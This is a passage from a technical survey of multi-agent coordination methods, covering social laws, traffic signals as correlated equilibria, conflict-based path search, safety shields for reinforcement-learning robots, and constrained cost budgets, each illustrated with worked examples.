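An action's possible results depend on the law in force. For example, a left turn at a junction could end in a crash without traffic rules, but suitable rules leave a completed turn as the only possible result. A stricter law makes the results of an agent's actions more predictable but leaves it fewer actions to choose from. To decide when the balance is right, the designer picks "focal" states, such as being at a possible destination. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a permitted plan that is certain to bring it to any other focal state, whatever the other agents do within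 the law. Collisions are not part of this definition and matter only because a robot that might crash has no plan that is certain to succeed.

Finding a useful law, or showing that none exists, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a search for a law. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds, with clauses such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*". In the translation, an agent has to pass through one state per clause, and it has separate actions for "*x*", "not *x*", and so on. The action "*x*" moves the agent forward only if the law forbids "not *x*". A law that lets the agent reach the end therefore makes at least one option true in every clause, without making any variable both true and false.

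A designer needs to find the law only once, which makes the result less discouraging. Shoham and Tennenholtz also identify easier cases, in which an agent's state consists of a few separate components, such as location and arm position, and only a few laws affect each component. A computer can then find a useful law in time that grows moderately with the number of states.

Yet designing a law that forbids as little as possible can be hard even for a single round of simultaneous choices. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, describe three factories that must each dump waste into a river once every three days. The fish die only if all three dump on the same day, so 24 of the 27 possible schedules are safe. A law that gives each factory its own day contains six bans and leaves one schedule. Banning factory A from dumping on day 1,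 B on day 2 and C on day 3 takes only three bans and leaves eight schedules, all safe. In general, a law works if it bans at least one action in every prohibited combination, and finding the smallest such set is NP-hard. Shi and Naumov show that the problem is equivalent to a well-studied one about graphs, so designers can use the approximate methods developed for that problem.

Agents may prefer a larger law to the smallest one, because each ban burdens some agents more than others. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) adds up what each candidate law achieves, subtracts a cost for every action the law bans, and compares the results. In its example, two agents share a storage device, and the desirable properties include one agent's ability to write to it immediately.

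### Checking a law, including when moves fail

A law can prevent every collision and still leave the robots stuck. Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, give the example of a rule that a car must yield to traffic from its right. If four cars reach a crossroads from four sides, each waits for the next and none moves. Their program checks for such failures by searching for a set of plans, one per agent, that would each succeed if the agent were alone, and an order of events in which those plans block each other. If no such combination exists, the law passes. A stricter test assumes that the other agents obey the law but care only about stopping one particular agent.

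That program assumes that every action does what the agent intends. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to robots that sometimes slip and that collect rewards rather than pursue a single goal. Its simplest example is a two-by-two grid of points. A blue robot is trying to get from the top left corner to the bottom right, and a red robot is trying to make the opposite trip. Each has two equally short routes, one through each free corner. If both choose by tossing a coin, they collide half the time, and without a law neither robot can guarantee itself anything. If both may move only clockwise, they pass through different corners and both arrive. This rule treats the robots alike, unlike any rule that gets a robot through the doorway. The choice of clockwise over anticlockwise is arbitrary, but here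 it makes neither robot's route longer.

To measure how well a law works, Fernandez and colleagues let each robot plan as if all the others followed a default policy, such as standing still. Let Eᵢ be the expected total reward of robot *i*'s best plan under this assumption. In reality, the others follow their own best plans. The environment is α-robust if every robot *i* still gets at least α × Eᵢ, whichever best plans the robots pick. An α of 1 means the robots can ignore each other without loss, and an α of 0.6 means a robot might lose up to 40 per cent of Eᵢ.

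They calculate α in two steps:

1. For each robot, solve its planning problem as if it were alone, and list all the actions that are optimal in each state. There may be several, as with the two routes on the small grid.
2. For each robot *i*, imagine one controller that picks every robot's action from these lists and tries to make robot *i*'s reward as low as possible. This is again a planning problem for a single decision-maker. Call the reward that remains Fᵢ. The highest α that the environment can guarantee is the smallest of the ratios Fᵢ/Eᵢ.

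The experiments used two robots on grids two points high and of varying length, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 100 for a collision. When moves always succeeded and each robot could drive along its own row, α was 1. When the robots had to swap diagonally opposite corners, α was low, because a robot can change rows at any column without lengthening its trip, and some combinations of these choices end in a crash. A law that made the robots travel clockwise and change rows as late as possible raised α to 1. When moves could fail, no law made α equal to 1.

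Fernandez and colleagues also tested a law that made robots drive slowly. A slow move carries twice the penalty of a fast one, but the robot never slips. For robots that passed each other in opposite lanes, the law was worthwhile whenever fast moves were unreliable. For robots that swapped corners under the clockwise law, it was worthwhile only on short grids, because on long ones the extra penalties outweighed the lower risk. Without the clockwise law it was useless, because the danger came from the choice of route rather than from slipping. A designer should therefore compare laws by α × Eᵢ, the reward a robot can count on, rather than by α alone. For example, a speed limit of 10 miles per hour would give cars a high α but make most journeys hardly worthwhile.

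### A signal that both robots can see

Fixed rules work on the grid because robots have room to go round each other. A doorway has no such room, so a fixed rule has to favour one robot. In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann described another way to coordinate, now called correlated equilibrium. Each player chooses an action based on a signal it sees, and no player can gain by ignoring its signal while the others follow theirs.

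In a version of the doorway example with slightly simpler rewards, each robot gets −10 if both go, 2 if it goes alone, and 0 otherwise. If neither robot has priority and each decides at random, the only equilibrium has each going with probability 1/6. Going then earns 2 × 5/6 − 10 × 1/6 = 0 on average, the same as waiting. The robots crash in 1 case out of 36, both wait in 25, and one gets through in the other 10.

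A traffic light that shows green to one robot at random and red to the other removes both the crashes and the standoffs. Each robot earns 1 on average instead of 0. A robot with a green light would lose 2 by waiting, and a robot with a red light would get −10 by going, so each has reason to obey as long as it expects the other to.

The light can also divide the passage in any proportion, though somebody has to set the shares, as on the river. If the left robot gets green 90 per cent of the time, it earns 1.8 on average and the right robot earns 0.2, and both still do best by obeying.

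Real traffic lights sometimes show red in every direction so that the junction can clear. If each robot sees only its own light, this weakens the incentive to obey, because the other robot may have a red light too. With these rewards, a robot benefits from obeying a red light only if the other robot has green at least one in six of the times it sees red. If the two robots get green equally often, the light can be red for both up to 5/7 of the time before a selfish robot starts to ignore it.

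### Planning every path centrally

A central planner that knows all the robots' positions and destinations needs no permanent rules, but the number of combinations makes planning difficult. If each robot has five options, including waiting, 20 robots have about 95 trillion possible joint moves at a single step.

Conflict-based search, which Sharon and colleagues (2015) describe, avoids listing the prohibited joint outcomes. It finds the shortest path for each robot, ignoring the others, and then looks for collisions. In their example, two mice each need three steps to reach a piece of cheese, and both paths go through point D at step 2. At most one mouse can be at D at that step in any valid plan, so the program creates two branches. One bars mouse 1 from D at step 2, and the other bars mouse 2. In each branch, the program replans only the restricted mouse's path. That mouse waits for a step,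 so the combined total rises from 6 steps to 7. If the new paths collide somewhere else, the program branches again.

Each branch replaces a joint prohibition with a rule for one robot, as a split does, but the rule covers only one point at one moment. The program also keeps both branches open until it has determined which is better. Every valid plan satisfies at least one of the two new restrictions, so none is lost. The program always continues with the best branch so far, so the first collision-free plan it finds is the best possible one. When both branches are equally good, as in the example in the survey *Where Paths Collide* (2025), the program returns whichever it examines first, so the search order determines which robot yields.

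The number of branches can grow exponentially. If no solution exists, as when two robots must swap ends of a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other, the search never stops unless a separate test has already detected this. According to Combrink and colleagues, planners that guarantee the best solution now handle a few hundred robots at most, and planners that may return a worse one handle thousands.

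They also measured how much the grid itself slows the robots down. When robots can start moving at any time and travel diagonally, their total travel time is on average at least 5 per cent lower on narrow maps and 17 per cent lower on open ones. Doubling the grid's resolution saves less than 3 per cent, because a robot that can't move diagonally has just as far to go on a fine grid as on a coarse one. But diagonal moves require a different description of the prohibited set, because two robots that cross a square along its two diagonals at the same time collide in the middle without ever sharing a grid point or a path segment.

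A planner can also borrow from social laws. Sharon and colleagues mention systems that give each row and column of the grid a direction, which leaves fewer conflicts to resolve. Such systems work well in open areas but can deadlock at bottlenecks. Where one company owns all the robots, as in many warehouses, central planning seems better because the planner can use the robots' actual destinations instead of preparing for all possible ones. Where the robots have different owners, a law is much less demanding because the owners don't have to reveal where their robots are going or hand over control of them.

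### Robots that break the law

All the guarantees for these traffic laws assume that every robot obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how vulnerable their system is to robots that don't. Under Traffic Law 1, if one robot stops, the robot behind drives into it, because it can't see the stopped robot and must keep moving. On the two-by-two grid of points, a robot that goes anticlockwise meets the other halfway.

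One response is to choose a law that no agent wants to break. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) studies two agents that judge each action by its worst possible result. A law is stable if, when the other agent obeys it, all of an agent's permitted actions guarantee the same payoff and no forbidden action guarantees a higher one.

Such a law can work better when it leaves some choice open. In one of Tennenholtz's games, both agents get a reasonable payoff if they keep to options A and B. If the law specifies exactly which of the two each agent must play, one of them can exploit this by switching to C or D. If the law only forbids C and D, a cheating agent doesn't know whether it will face A or B, and this makes cheating risky because C can turn out badly against A, and D against B. However, some games have no stable law, and finding one where it exists is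 NP-complete in general.

Stability also depends on how agents weigh risks. Suppose a law at the doorway requires the right robot to always wait but lets the left robot go or wait. A right robot that considers only the worst case will obey, because it could lose 10 by going. A right robot that maximizes its average reward will break the law if the left robot goes less than one time in six.

Some agents will disobey even against their own interest, because of a fault, a lost message or a virus. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), in *Robust Normative Systems*, therefore ask how many agents have to comply for a law to work. They call a law *k*-robust if it achieves its purpose whenever at least *k* agents comply, whoever they are, and never when fewer do. A law's resilience is the largest number of agents that can disobey, whoever they are, without defeating its purpose.

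In one example, four people share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. A needs the printer and a PC, B the printer and a scanner, C a scanner and a PC, and D only a scanner. The law requires anyone who holds everything they need to release it all at their next turn, so that everyone repeatedly gets what they need. A and B must both comply, because either could keep the only printer forever. At least one of C and D must also comply, because together they could keep both scanners. The law can therefore work with only three obedient people, but its resilience is 0, because A's disobedience alone defeats it. If A leaves, any two of the remaining three are enough, and the resilience rises to 1. If all four people need only a PC, it is 2. The law is worded the same way in each case, so its resilience depends on how scarce the resources are.

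The same reasoning applies to a wider doorway that lets three of ten robots through at once. If the law permits three robots to go, one disobedient robot can cause a jam. If it permits only one, two robots can disobey without causing a jam, but two thirds of the capacity goes unused when everyone obeys.

A weaker law may be enough if its aim is that somebody is always answerable for the harm. Shi and Naumov show that banning A from dumping on day 1 achieves this for the three factories. If the fish die on day 1, A has broken the law. The fish can still die on day 2 or 3 without anyone breaking the law, but B and C are then both responsible, because each could have prevented it by dumping on day 1, when A's absence makes it safe. With no ban, no factory has a day on which it can be sure of not contributing to the harm, so nobody is responsible in this sense. The weaker law lets the factories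 negotiate a schedule, but the fish may die if they fail.

Breaking a rule sometimes prevents the harm that the rule is meant to avoid. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary violations from justified exceptions, civil disobedience meant to change a rule, and trolling. It proposes that an institution waive the penalty for justified exceptions, and that it still penalize civil disobedience but treat it as a sign that the rule may need reform. In one example of a justified exception, a user tells a robot guide dog to cross on a green light, but the dog detects a car running the red light and moves away from the road. If the dog had followed the traffic law to the letter, it would have walked into a collision.

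## Shields that block dangerous joint moves by learning agents

A traffic law protects robots only if they obey it, and robots that learn by trial and error can't be relied on to obey, because they find out which moves are bad by making them. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, tried to teach two simulated robots not to collide by raising the penalty for collisions. When each robot learned as if it were alone, even heavy penalties did not reliably prevent collisions, and on two of the four maps the robots stopped trying to reach their targets. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, note that the right penalty for a car crash would be infinite. Learning algorithms can't handle an infinite penalty, and the car would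 still have to crash to learn from it.

A shield prevents a learner from taking unsafe actions, starting with the first step of training. It either replaces an unsafe action after the learner proposes it or gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for a single learner, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended it to several learners.

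### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". G means "always", X means "at the next step", and W is the "weak until" from the doorway example. A rule that two robots must never both be in a corridor looks like this:

G ¬(in₁ ∧ in₂)

It reads: "at every step, it is not the case that robot 1 and robot 2 are both in the corridor." A rule about order in time can be almost as short:

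G (in₁ → X ¬in₂)

This rule requires that whenever robot 1 is in the corridor, robot 2 is not in it one step later. The corridor therefore stays empty for at least one step between robot 1 leaving and robot 2 entering.

Shields enforce safety rules, which can only be broken at a definite moment and can't be repaired afterwards. "Both robots get through within 30 steps" is a safety rule, but "both robots eventually get through" is not, because however long they have waited, they might still get through later. A shield built from the first corridor formula lets both robots wait outside forever, so the reward has to give them a reason to move.

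### From a formula to a list of permitted moves

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues work through a row of six cells, with a blue robot immediately to the left of an orange one. Each can move left, move right or stay. A program builds the shield in five steps:

1. The designer supplies a simplified model of the environment. Here it records only the distance between the robots and how each joint action changes it.
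2. The program turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads events one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The first corridor formula needs two states, "unbroken" and "broken". The second needs another, to record that robot 1 was in the corridor one step ago.
3. The program combines the model and the automaton into a safety game. The robots together form one player, which picks a joint action. The environment is the other player and may pick any result that the model allows, however unlikely.
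4. Working backwards from the broken positions, the program marks every position from which the environment can force a loss whatever the robots do. It repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked positions are the winning region.
5. In each position of the winning region, the shield permits the joint actions that are certain to keep the game inside it.

When the two robots are next to each other, this leaves six of the nine joint actions:

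| | Orange left | Orange stays | Orange right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue left** | safe | safe | safe |
| **Blue stays** | collision | safe | safe |
| **Blue right** | collision | collision | safe |

When one empty cell separates the robots, the shield blocks only the joint action in which they move towards each other. It blocks nothing when they are farther apart.

The backward search matters most when robots can't stop immediately. Suppose two robots enter a four-cell corridor from opposite ends, and neither can stop or reverse once inside. A collision is certain as soon as both have entered, even though they are still three cells apart. So even if the designer prohibits only collisions, the shield will keep the second robot out while the first is inside.

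### One shield for all the robots

A central shield receives every robot's proposed action and can permit all six safe joint actions. If the orange robot tries to move left while the blue one stays, the shield makes the orange robot stay too and deducts 1 from its reward.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues require the shield to change as few robots' actions as possible. In the table, a shield following this rule treats the robots unequally when they drive straight at each other. Making both stay would change two actions, while turning one round so that both move in the same direction changes only one. The shield therefore sends one robot backwards and lets the other advance, and the formula doesn't determine which one reverses.

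In tests on the four maps, robots using a learning method that takes the other robot into account when conflicts arise averaged 0.2 to 0.9 collisions. With a central shield they had none, and they earned more reward on three of the maps.

The computation needed to build a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two robots on these maps. Before duplicate and unreachable states were removed, the shield that Melcer and colleagues later built for two robots on the same kind of map had 71,130 states, and the one for two agents with momentum had 170,348.

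### Shields for parts of the map

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also tried factored shields, each of which monitors one area and the robots in it. In the row of six cells, one shield could cover cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6. To move from cell 4 to cell 3, the orange robot must request to leave one shield and join the other. If the blue robot is staying in cell 3, the first shield rejects the request and the orange robot stays in cell 4. Because the request may be rejected, the second shield keeps other robots out of cell 4 until the orange robot has left.

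With this method, four agents in two navigation tasks had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes (an episode is one attempt from start to finish). Without shields, they had about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other.

Agents can lose time when crossing between areas. On one of the maps for two robots, the average reward was 38 with factored shields and 74 with a central one. The designer also has to choose the areas by hand and name a default action that is always safe. "Stay" works for a robot that can stop immediately, but an aircraft has no obvious equivalent.

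### One shield per robot

Central and factored shields both need working communication while the robots move. Melcer and colleagues' 2022 method removes this need by taking a finished central shield and splitting the permitted joint actions in each state into one set per robot.

Their algorithm picks one safe joint action and then tries to add individual actions one by one. In the table above, suppose it starts from "both stay":

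- Blue left adds only (left, stay), which is safe, so the algorithm accepts it.
- Blue right would add (right, stay), a collision, so the algorithm rejects it.
- Orange left would add (stay, left), also a collision, so the algorithm rejects it.
- Orange right adds (stay, right) and (left, right). Both are safe, so the algorithm accepts it.

Blue may now go left or stay, and orange may go right or stay, which keeps four of the six safe joint actions. If the algorithm starts from "both left" instead, blue must always go left while orange may do anything. If it starts from "both right", orange must always go right while blue may do anything. Each of these two splits keeps only three safe joint actions.

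The agents' shields must also stay synchronized. Melcer and colleagues describe agents that each control a valve and can see whether water is flowing but can't see the other agents' valves. If no water flows, another agent's valve may be closed, or it may be open with no water arriving at that moment. If a shield's next state depends on which of these is true, the agent can't update it reliably. The algorithm therefore also rejects any action that would leave an agent unable to determine its shield's next state.

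In tests, robots with split shields had no safety violations and did about as well as those with a central shield. The difference from unshielded robots was largest when two robots had momentum but could see only each other's relative position. Starting from random positions, the unshielded pair averaged about 116 violations per 100 test episodes and a return of 33. With split shields, the pair had no violations and an average return of 80, because the shields could calculate speeds from changes in position.

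### When no useful split exists

If a central shield exists and all robots see the same safety-relevant information, the shield can always be split among them, because the designer can fix one safe joint action for each state in advance. Such a split may be useless, since it leaves the robots nothing to learn and may make them all wait.

When agents observe different things, there may be no way to split a shield between them. In an example from the 2024 paper by Melcer and colleagues, two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, but only agent 1 can tell the states apart. A split that fixes agent 1's action fails because agent 2 would have to adapt to a difference it can't see. A split that fixes agent 2's action works because agent 1 can adapt. If neither agent could tell the states apart, every split would fail, because they would have to use the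 same pair of actions in both states, and no pair meets both requirements.

The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the number of states, and the general problem is undecidable, so no program can solve every case. Melcer and colleagues translate the search into a large logic problem and run a solver on it. The search always finishes, but it sometimes fails to find a shield that exists.

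### Contracts between robots

At the doorway, a robot can go only if it can rely on the other to wait. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* allows this kind of reliance if the agents can be ordered so that each relies only on those before it. Adalat and colleagues do not require such an order. They give each agent an obligation written in temporal logic. Together these obligations form a contract, and each agent's shield may assume that all the other agents meet theirs.

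This looks like circular reasoning, since agent A's safety depends on B's promise and B's may depend on A's. Adalat and colleagues avoid the problem by checking the whole contract at once:

1. The obligations together must imply the joint rule.
2. The program takes all positions in which nobody has broken an obligation. It discards any position where it can't give every agent at least one action such that all combinations lead to positions still on the list. It repeats this until the list stops shrinking.
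3. If the starting position is still on the list, the program certifies the contract.

The circular reasoning is then valid because it works by induction over time. All obligations hold at the start, and if they hold at one step, the permitted actions ensure that they hold at the next.

The program certifies contracts before training begins, and often finds several. A multi-armed bandit, a method named after slot machines, then chooses among them. It trains the agents under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, records the team's reward, and tries another. Once it has tried them all, it picks the contract with the highest value of

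recent average reward + β √(log(1 + N) / n).

Here *n* is the number of blocks run under that contract and *N* is the total for all contracts. Older blocks count less because the agents keep improving. The second term favours contracts with little recent data. Contracts change only between episodes, so the guarantee holds throughout.

Adalat and colleagues tested this in six environments. The last column shows whether the joint rule also has a workable cautious split, like the one that left both robots waiting at the doorway.

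| Environment | What must never happen | Contracts checked | Certified | Cautious split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | A following car gets too close or falls too far behind | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Flatland | Trains deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | A robot tries to load food without enough help | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
| Connector | A robot blocks another's reserved route | 4,097 | 81 | no |
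| RWARE (warehouse) | An empty robot stays in the way of one carrying a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | no |
| Pressure Plate | The runner loses its way back before reaching the goal | 2 | 1 | no |

The cautious method fails in Connector, for example, because a robot can't force a teammate off its reserved route and so can't guarantee on its own that the route stays clear. A contract can require the teammate to stay away.

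The comparison covered 15 variants of learning algorithm, including agents that learn separately, agents that share information in training, methods that apply an adjustable penalty to violations, and ordinary shields. A shielded central controller indicated how much reward the team could earn if one program chose every action. In the three environments with a cautious split, agents using contracts earned more than agents using ordinary split shields and came close to the central controller. Ordinary split shields could not be used in Connector and RWARE. In Pressure Plate, the stand-in for them kept the runner from ever entering the doors.

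The results are good, but each environment had only two or three learning agents, and each result comes from three runs. The experiments provide less evidence about the bandit than about the contracts, since in Pressure Plate the bandit had only one contract to choose from. Agents also cannot achieve the best safe behaviour if no contract on the list permits it, and the list contains only short formulas.

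### What the guarantee depends on

The proof that a shield works applies to a model, so it is only as reliable as that model. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) warn in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield can't prevent a danger the model leaves out. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their models with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had an accurate one.

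The table for the blue and orange robots contains a possible error of this kind. It counts "both left" as safe, which assumes that blue moves. If blue is against a wall, it stays put and orange drives into blue. A model that allows for failed moves would permit only four joint actions, the same four that remain after the split from "both stay".

The model also has to include every agent without a shield. Melcer and colleagues assume that all agents follow the protocol, so the model must treat a person or another company's robot as part of the environment, which may behave in the worst possible way. Contracts add a further difficulty because one agent's safety can depend on what another does. If a robot holding a door open in Pressure Plate breaks down and rolls off its plate, the runner may be trapped even though its own shield works perfectly.

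Two lines of work try to build shields with less prior knowledge. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields for a single agent from ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, and estimates those ranges from samples. Melcer and colleagues (2025) use neural networks to learn a shield for each agent without a model or a written rule. The networks learn from examples of unsafe joint actions, so some violations have to happen first. The learned shields greatly reduce violations but do not guarantee that none occur. The method also assumes that every state has a safe joint action, which often isn't true of vehicles with momentum.

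### Robots that see only part of the map

A robot with limited sight must account for every situation consistent with what it has seen. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each robot a shield that keeps a list of these situations and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. If no such action exists, the shield reports failure.

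They tested robots that picked at random among their permitted moves. On a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles, two robots without shields collided in 73 per cent of runs. With the less restrictive of two shields they never collided, but the other results depended heavily on how far they could see:

| Robots | Sight (cells) | Collision | Shield failure | All reached targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
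| 2 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 2% | 53% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 41% | 26% |

The more restrictive shield never failed on this grid, but it mostly made the robots stand still, and at best about 5 per cent of runs ended with every robot at its target. All five rows would look equally good if a report gave only the collision rate.

Robots that cannot see can still act safely if they can count steps. In another example, Yang and Yoshida give two blind robots a fixed three-step timetable that takes both to their targets without a collision. This works because the designer knows where the robots start.

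In single-agent experiments, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) found that a learner with a good estimate of the true state still made unsafe choices until it also had a shield. The learner could later learn to imitate the shield if the researchers switched the shield off gradually.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

Sometimes no action is completely safe, because a sensor may fail or another aircraft may behave erratically. A shield that allows only completely safe actions would then block everything. Probabilistic shields instead block actions whose risk is too high, but limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole mission.

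Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and a limit of 10 per cent on the total risk. At each step the agent can take a safe action or one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, so the limit allows only one risky action. A shield that evaluates each step separately would permit the risky action every time, because the agent could still take only safe actions afterwards. An agent that took the risk at all four steps would have a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, chance of disaster.

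A shield that remembers past risks can keep an agent's overall risk within a set limit, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both guarantee such a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Their proof amounts to a case in which a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and a fatal one, and the limit on the risk of death is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal exit in only one room just meets the limit, while one that takes it in both makes death certain. The shield has information only about the room the agent is in, so it can't distinguish the two policies when the agent chooses a fatal exit.

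The doorway problem with two robots also arises with one agent that could be in either of two rooms. A shield can permit the fatal exit in one room if it blocks the fatal exit in the other. Heck and colleagues build shields of this kind from records of past behaviour. These shields keep the guarantee and permit more actions as the records grow, but they may need very large records before they permit many. Their simpler cautious shield, which uses worst-case assumptions about everything it can't observe, permitted the same actions in their experiments as a shield that allows no risk.

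## Robot teams trained under a shared cost budget

A designer needs a model of what can go wrong before training starts to build a shield, but needs only a signal that registers harm when it happens to use a cost budget. The designer attaches a penalty to each unsafe event, sets an upper limit on the expected total penalty, and lets the robots learn to stay below it.

The formal model is the constrained Markov game, which adds a cost *c* and a limit *d* to an ordinary Markov game. If the robots share one reward *r*, the aim is to find the joint policy that

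maximizes E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] while E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

As before, *s* is the state and *a* the joint action. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where one program has access to all the information. Afterwards, each robot acts on its own observations.

### Whose actions the cost depends on

Whether a budget can express a joint prohibition depends on what goes into the cost. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini et al., 2024) defines individual constraints with a separate cost for each agent, cᵢ(s, aᵢ), which depends on the state and that agent's own action. *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang et al., 2025) uses a narrower cost that depends only on the agent's own state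 and action. This suits the paper's example, a wireless network in which each transmitter has its own sending budget.

At the doorway, a cost of this kind can't rule out "both go" when the robots choose. Suppose the left robot's cost for going is low enough to let it through while the right robot waits. Its cost is the same if the right robot also goes, because the formula does not include the right robot's action. If the right robot can likewise go while the left one waits, both can go without exceeding their limits. The permitted joint actions again form a rectangle, as they did when the designer split the prohibition into individual rules.

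The designer can get around this if the state records every robot's position. The cost of the collision can then be assigned one step later, when the state shows two robots jammed in the door. If the cost depends only on a robot's own state, that state must include some sign of the crash, such as a bumper sensor reading.

Costs that depend on the joint action avoid the problem. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) gives each agent its own cost of this form, cᵢ(s, a), and its own limit. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) uses a single cost and limit for the whole team. Either version can assign a cost only to "both go". If every limit is zero, the two versions prohibit the same things, since costs can't be negative. With positive limits they differ, because separate limits also determine how much of the harm each robot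 may be involved in.

### A budget is weaker than a ban

A limit of one collision per episode on average allows one collision in every episode or, as with the shifts at the doorway, none in 99 episodes and 100 in the next. It still limits how often bad episodes can happen, since at most one episode in 100 can have 100 or more collisions, and at most one in ten can have ten or more.

A designer who wants almost every episode to be free of collisions can set the limit at 0.001, but it is hard to check that the team meets it. Being 95 per cent confident that fewer than one episode in 1,000 has a collision takes about 3,000 episodes in a row without one. A limit of exactly zero is in theory a ban on collisions, but the learning methods still rely on estimates.

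Some papers discount costs as well as rewards, which weakens the budget further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth as much as one at the start, so the budget barely limits collisions late in a long episode.

In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) prove that their method keeps the long-run average cost within the limit under certain conditions. They add that the proof does not bound how many episodes exceed the limit, and that anyone who can't tolerate a single violation would also need a shield.

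### Updating in turn or charging a price

Shangding Gu and colleagues introduced the two best-known algorithms for constrained teams in 2021 and published a journal version in 2023. The algorithms now serve mainly as baselines for newer methods.

In MACPO (Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation), the robots update their policies one after another:

1. The first robot uses recent episodes to estimate how small changes to its policy would affect the team's reward and cost.
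2. These estimates are reliable only near the current policy, so the robot considers only changes within a "trust region", which limits how far its action probabilities may move.
3. Within this region, it picks the change that promises the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. If no change does so, it picks one that lowers the cost.
4. The next robot does the same, but takes the first robot's new policy into account.

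Updating in turn matters because changes that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose two robots at the doorway each go with probability 0.1, so they collide in 1 per cent of encounters, and the limit is 2 per cent. Either robot could double its probability to 0.2 and stay within the limit, but if both did so at once, the collision rate would rise to 4 per cent. When they update in turn, the first robot moves to 0.2 and the second can't raise its probability without exceeding the limit. The order of updates therefore helps determine which robot gets through more often.

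In theory, this procedure has guarantees on both reward and cost. But Zheng and colleagues point out that versions using neural networks rely on samples and approximations, so these versions do not guarantee that every run stays within the limit.

MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier, a price on harm like the pollution charge on the river, to MAPPO, a widely used method for training cooperative teams. It scores each action by how much more reward the action brings than expected, minus λ times how much more cost it brings. After each batch of episodes with average cost C, the program adjusts the multiplier with a small step size η:

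λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)).

The weight λ on cost rises while the team exceeds its budget and falls while the team is below it. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) illustrates the effect with two actions, each scored as its reward minus λ times its cost. Action A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 5, and action B has a reward of 9 and a cost of 1. At λ = 0, A scores higher. At λ = 0.5, A scores 7.5 and B scores 8.5. B becomes the better choice once λ passes 0.25, so a team that keeps choosing A and exceeding its budget will eventually switch to B.

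### Dividing the budget

A team budget doesn't specify how much of it each robot may use. Suppose two robots may spend a combined ten minutes per shift in an aisle that people also use. Robot 1 has many deliveries there, and *x* minutes in the aisle are worth 18x − x² to the team. For robot 2, *y* minutes are worth 6y − y². Without a limit, they would use 9 and 3 minutes. Under the limit, the best plan is 8 minutes for robot 1 and 2 for robot 2, which is worth 88.

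If the designer gives each robot an equal share of 5 minutes, this plan is no longer allowed, although it is just as safe by the team's own standard. Robot 1 has to stop at 5 minutes, and Robot 2 still uses only 3 because more time would add no value. The total value falls to 74, and two of the ten minutes go unused.

In experiments, Aydeniz and colleagues compared a single budget for the whole team with one split equally among the robots. Early attempts at coordination often cause collisions, so robots under a strict budget may learn to stay still before they discover anything useful. Their method, E2C, also addresses this problem. Many learning methods encourage exploration by rewarding randomness in the robots' actions, but random actions cause accidents. E2C instead gives robots a bonus for unfamiliar observations. In the simplest version, the bonus is 1 divided by the number of times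 the robot has made a similar observation in that episode.

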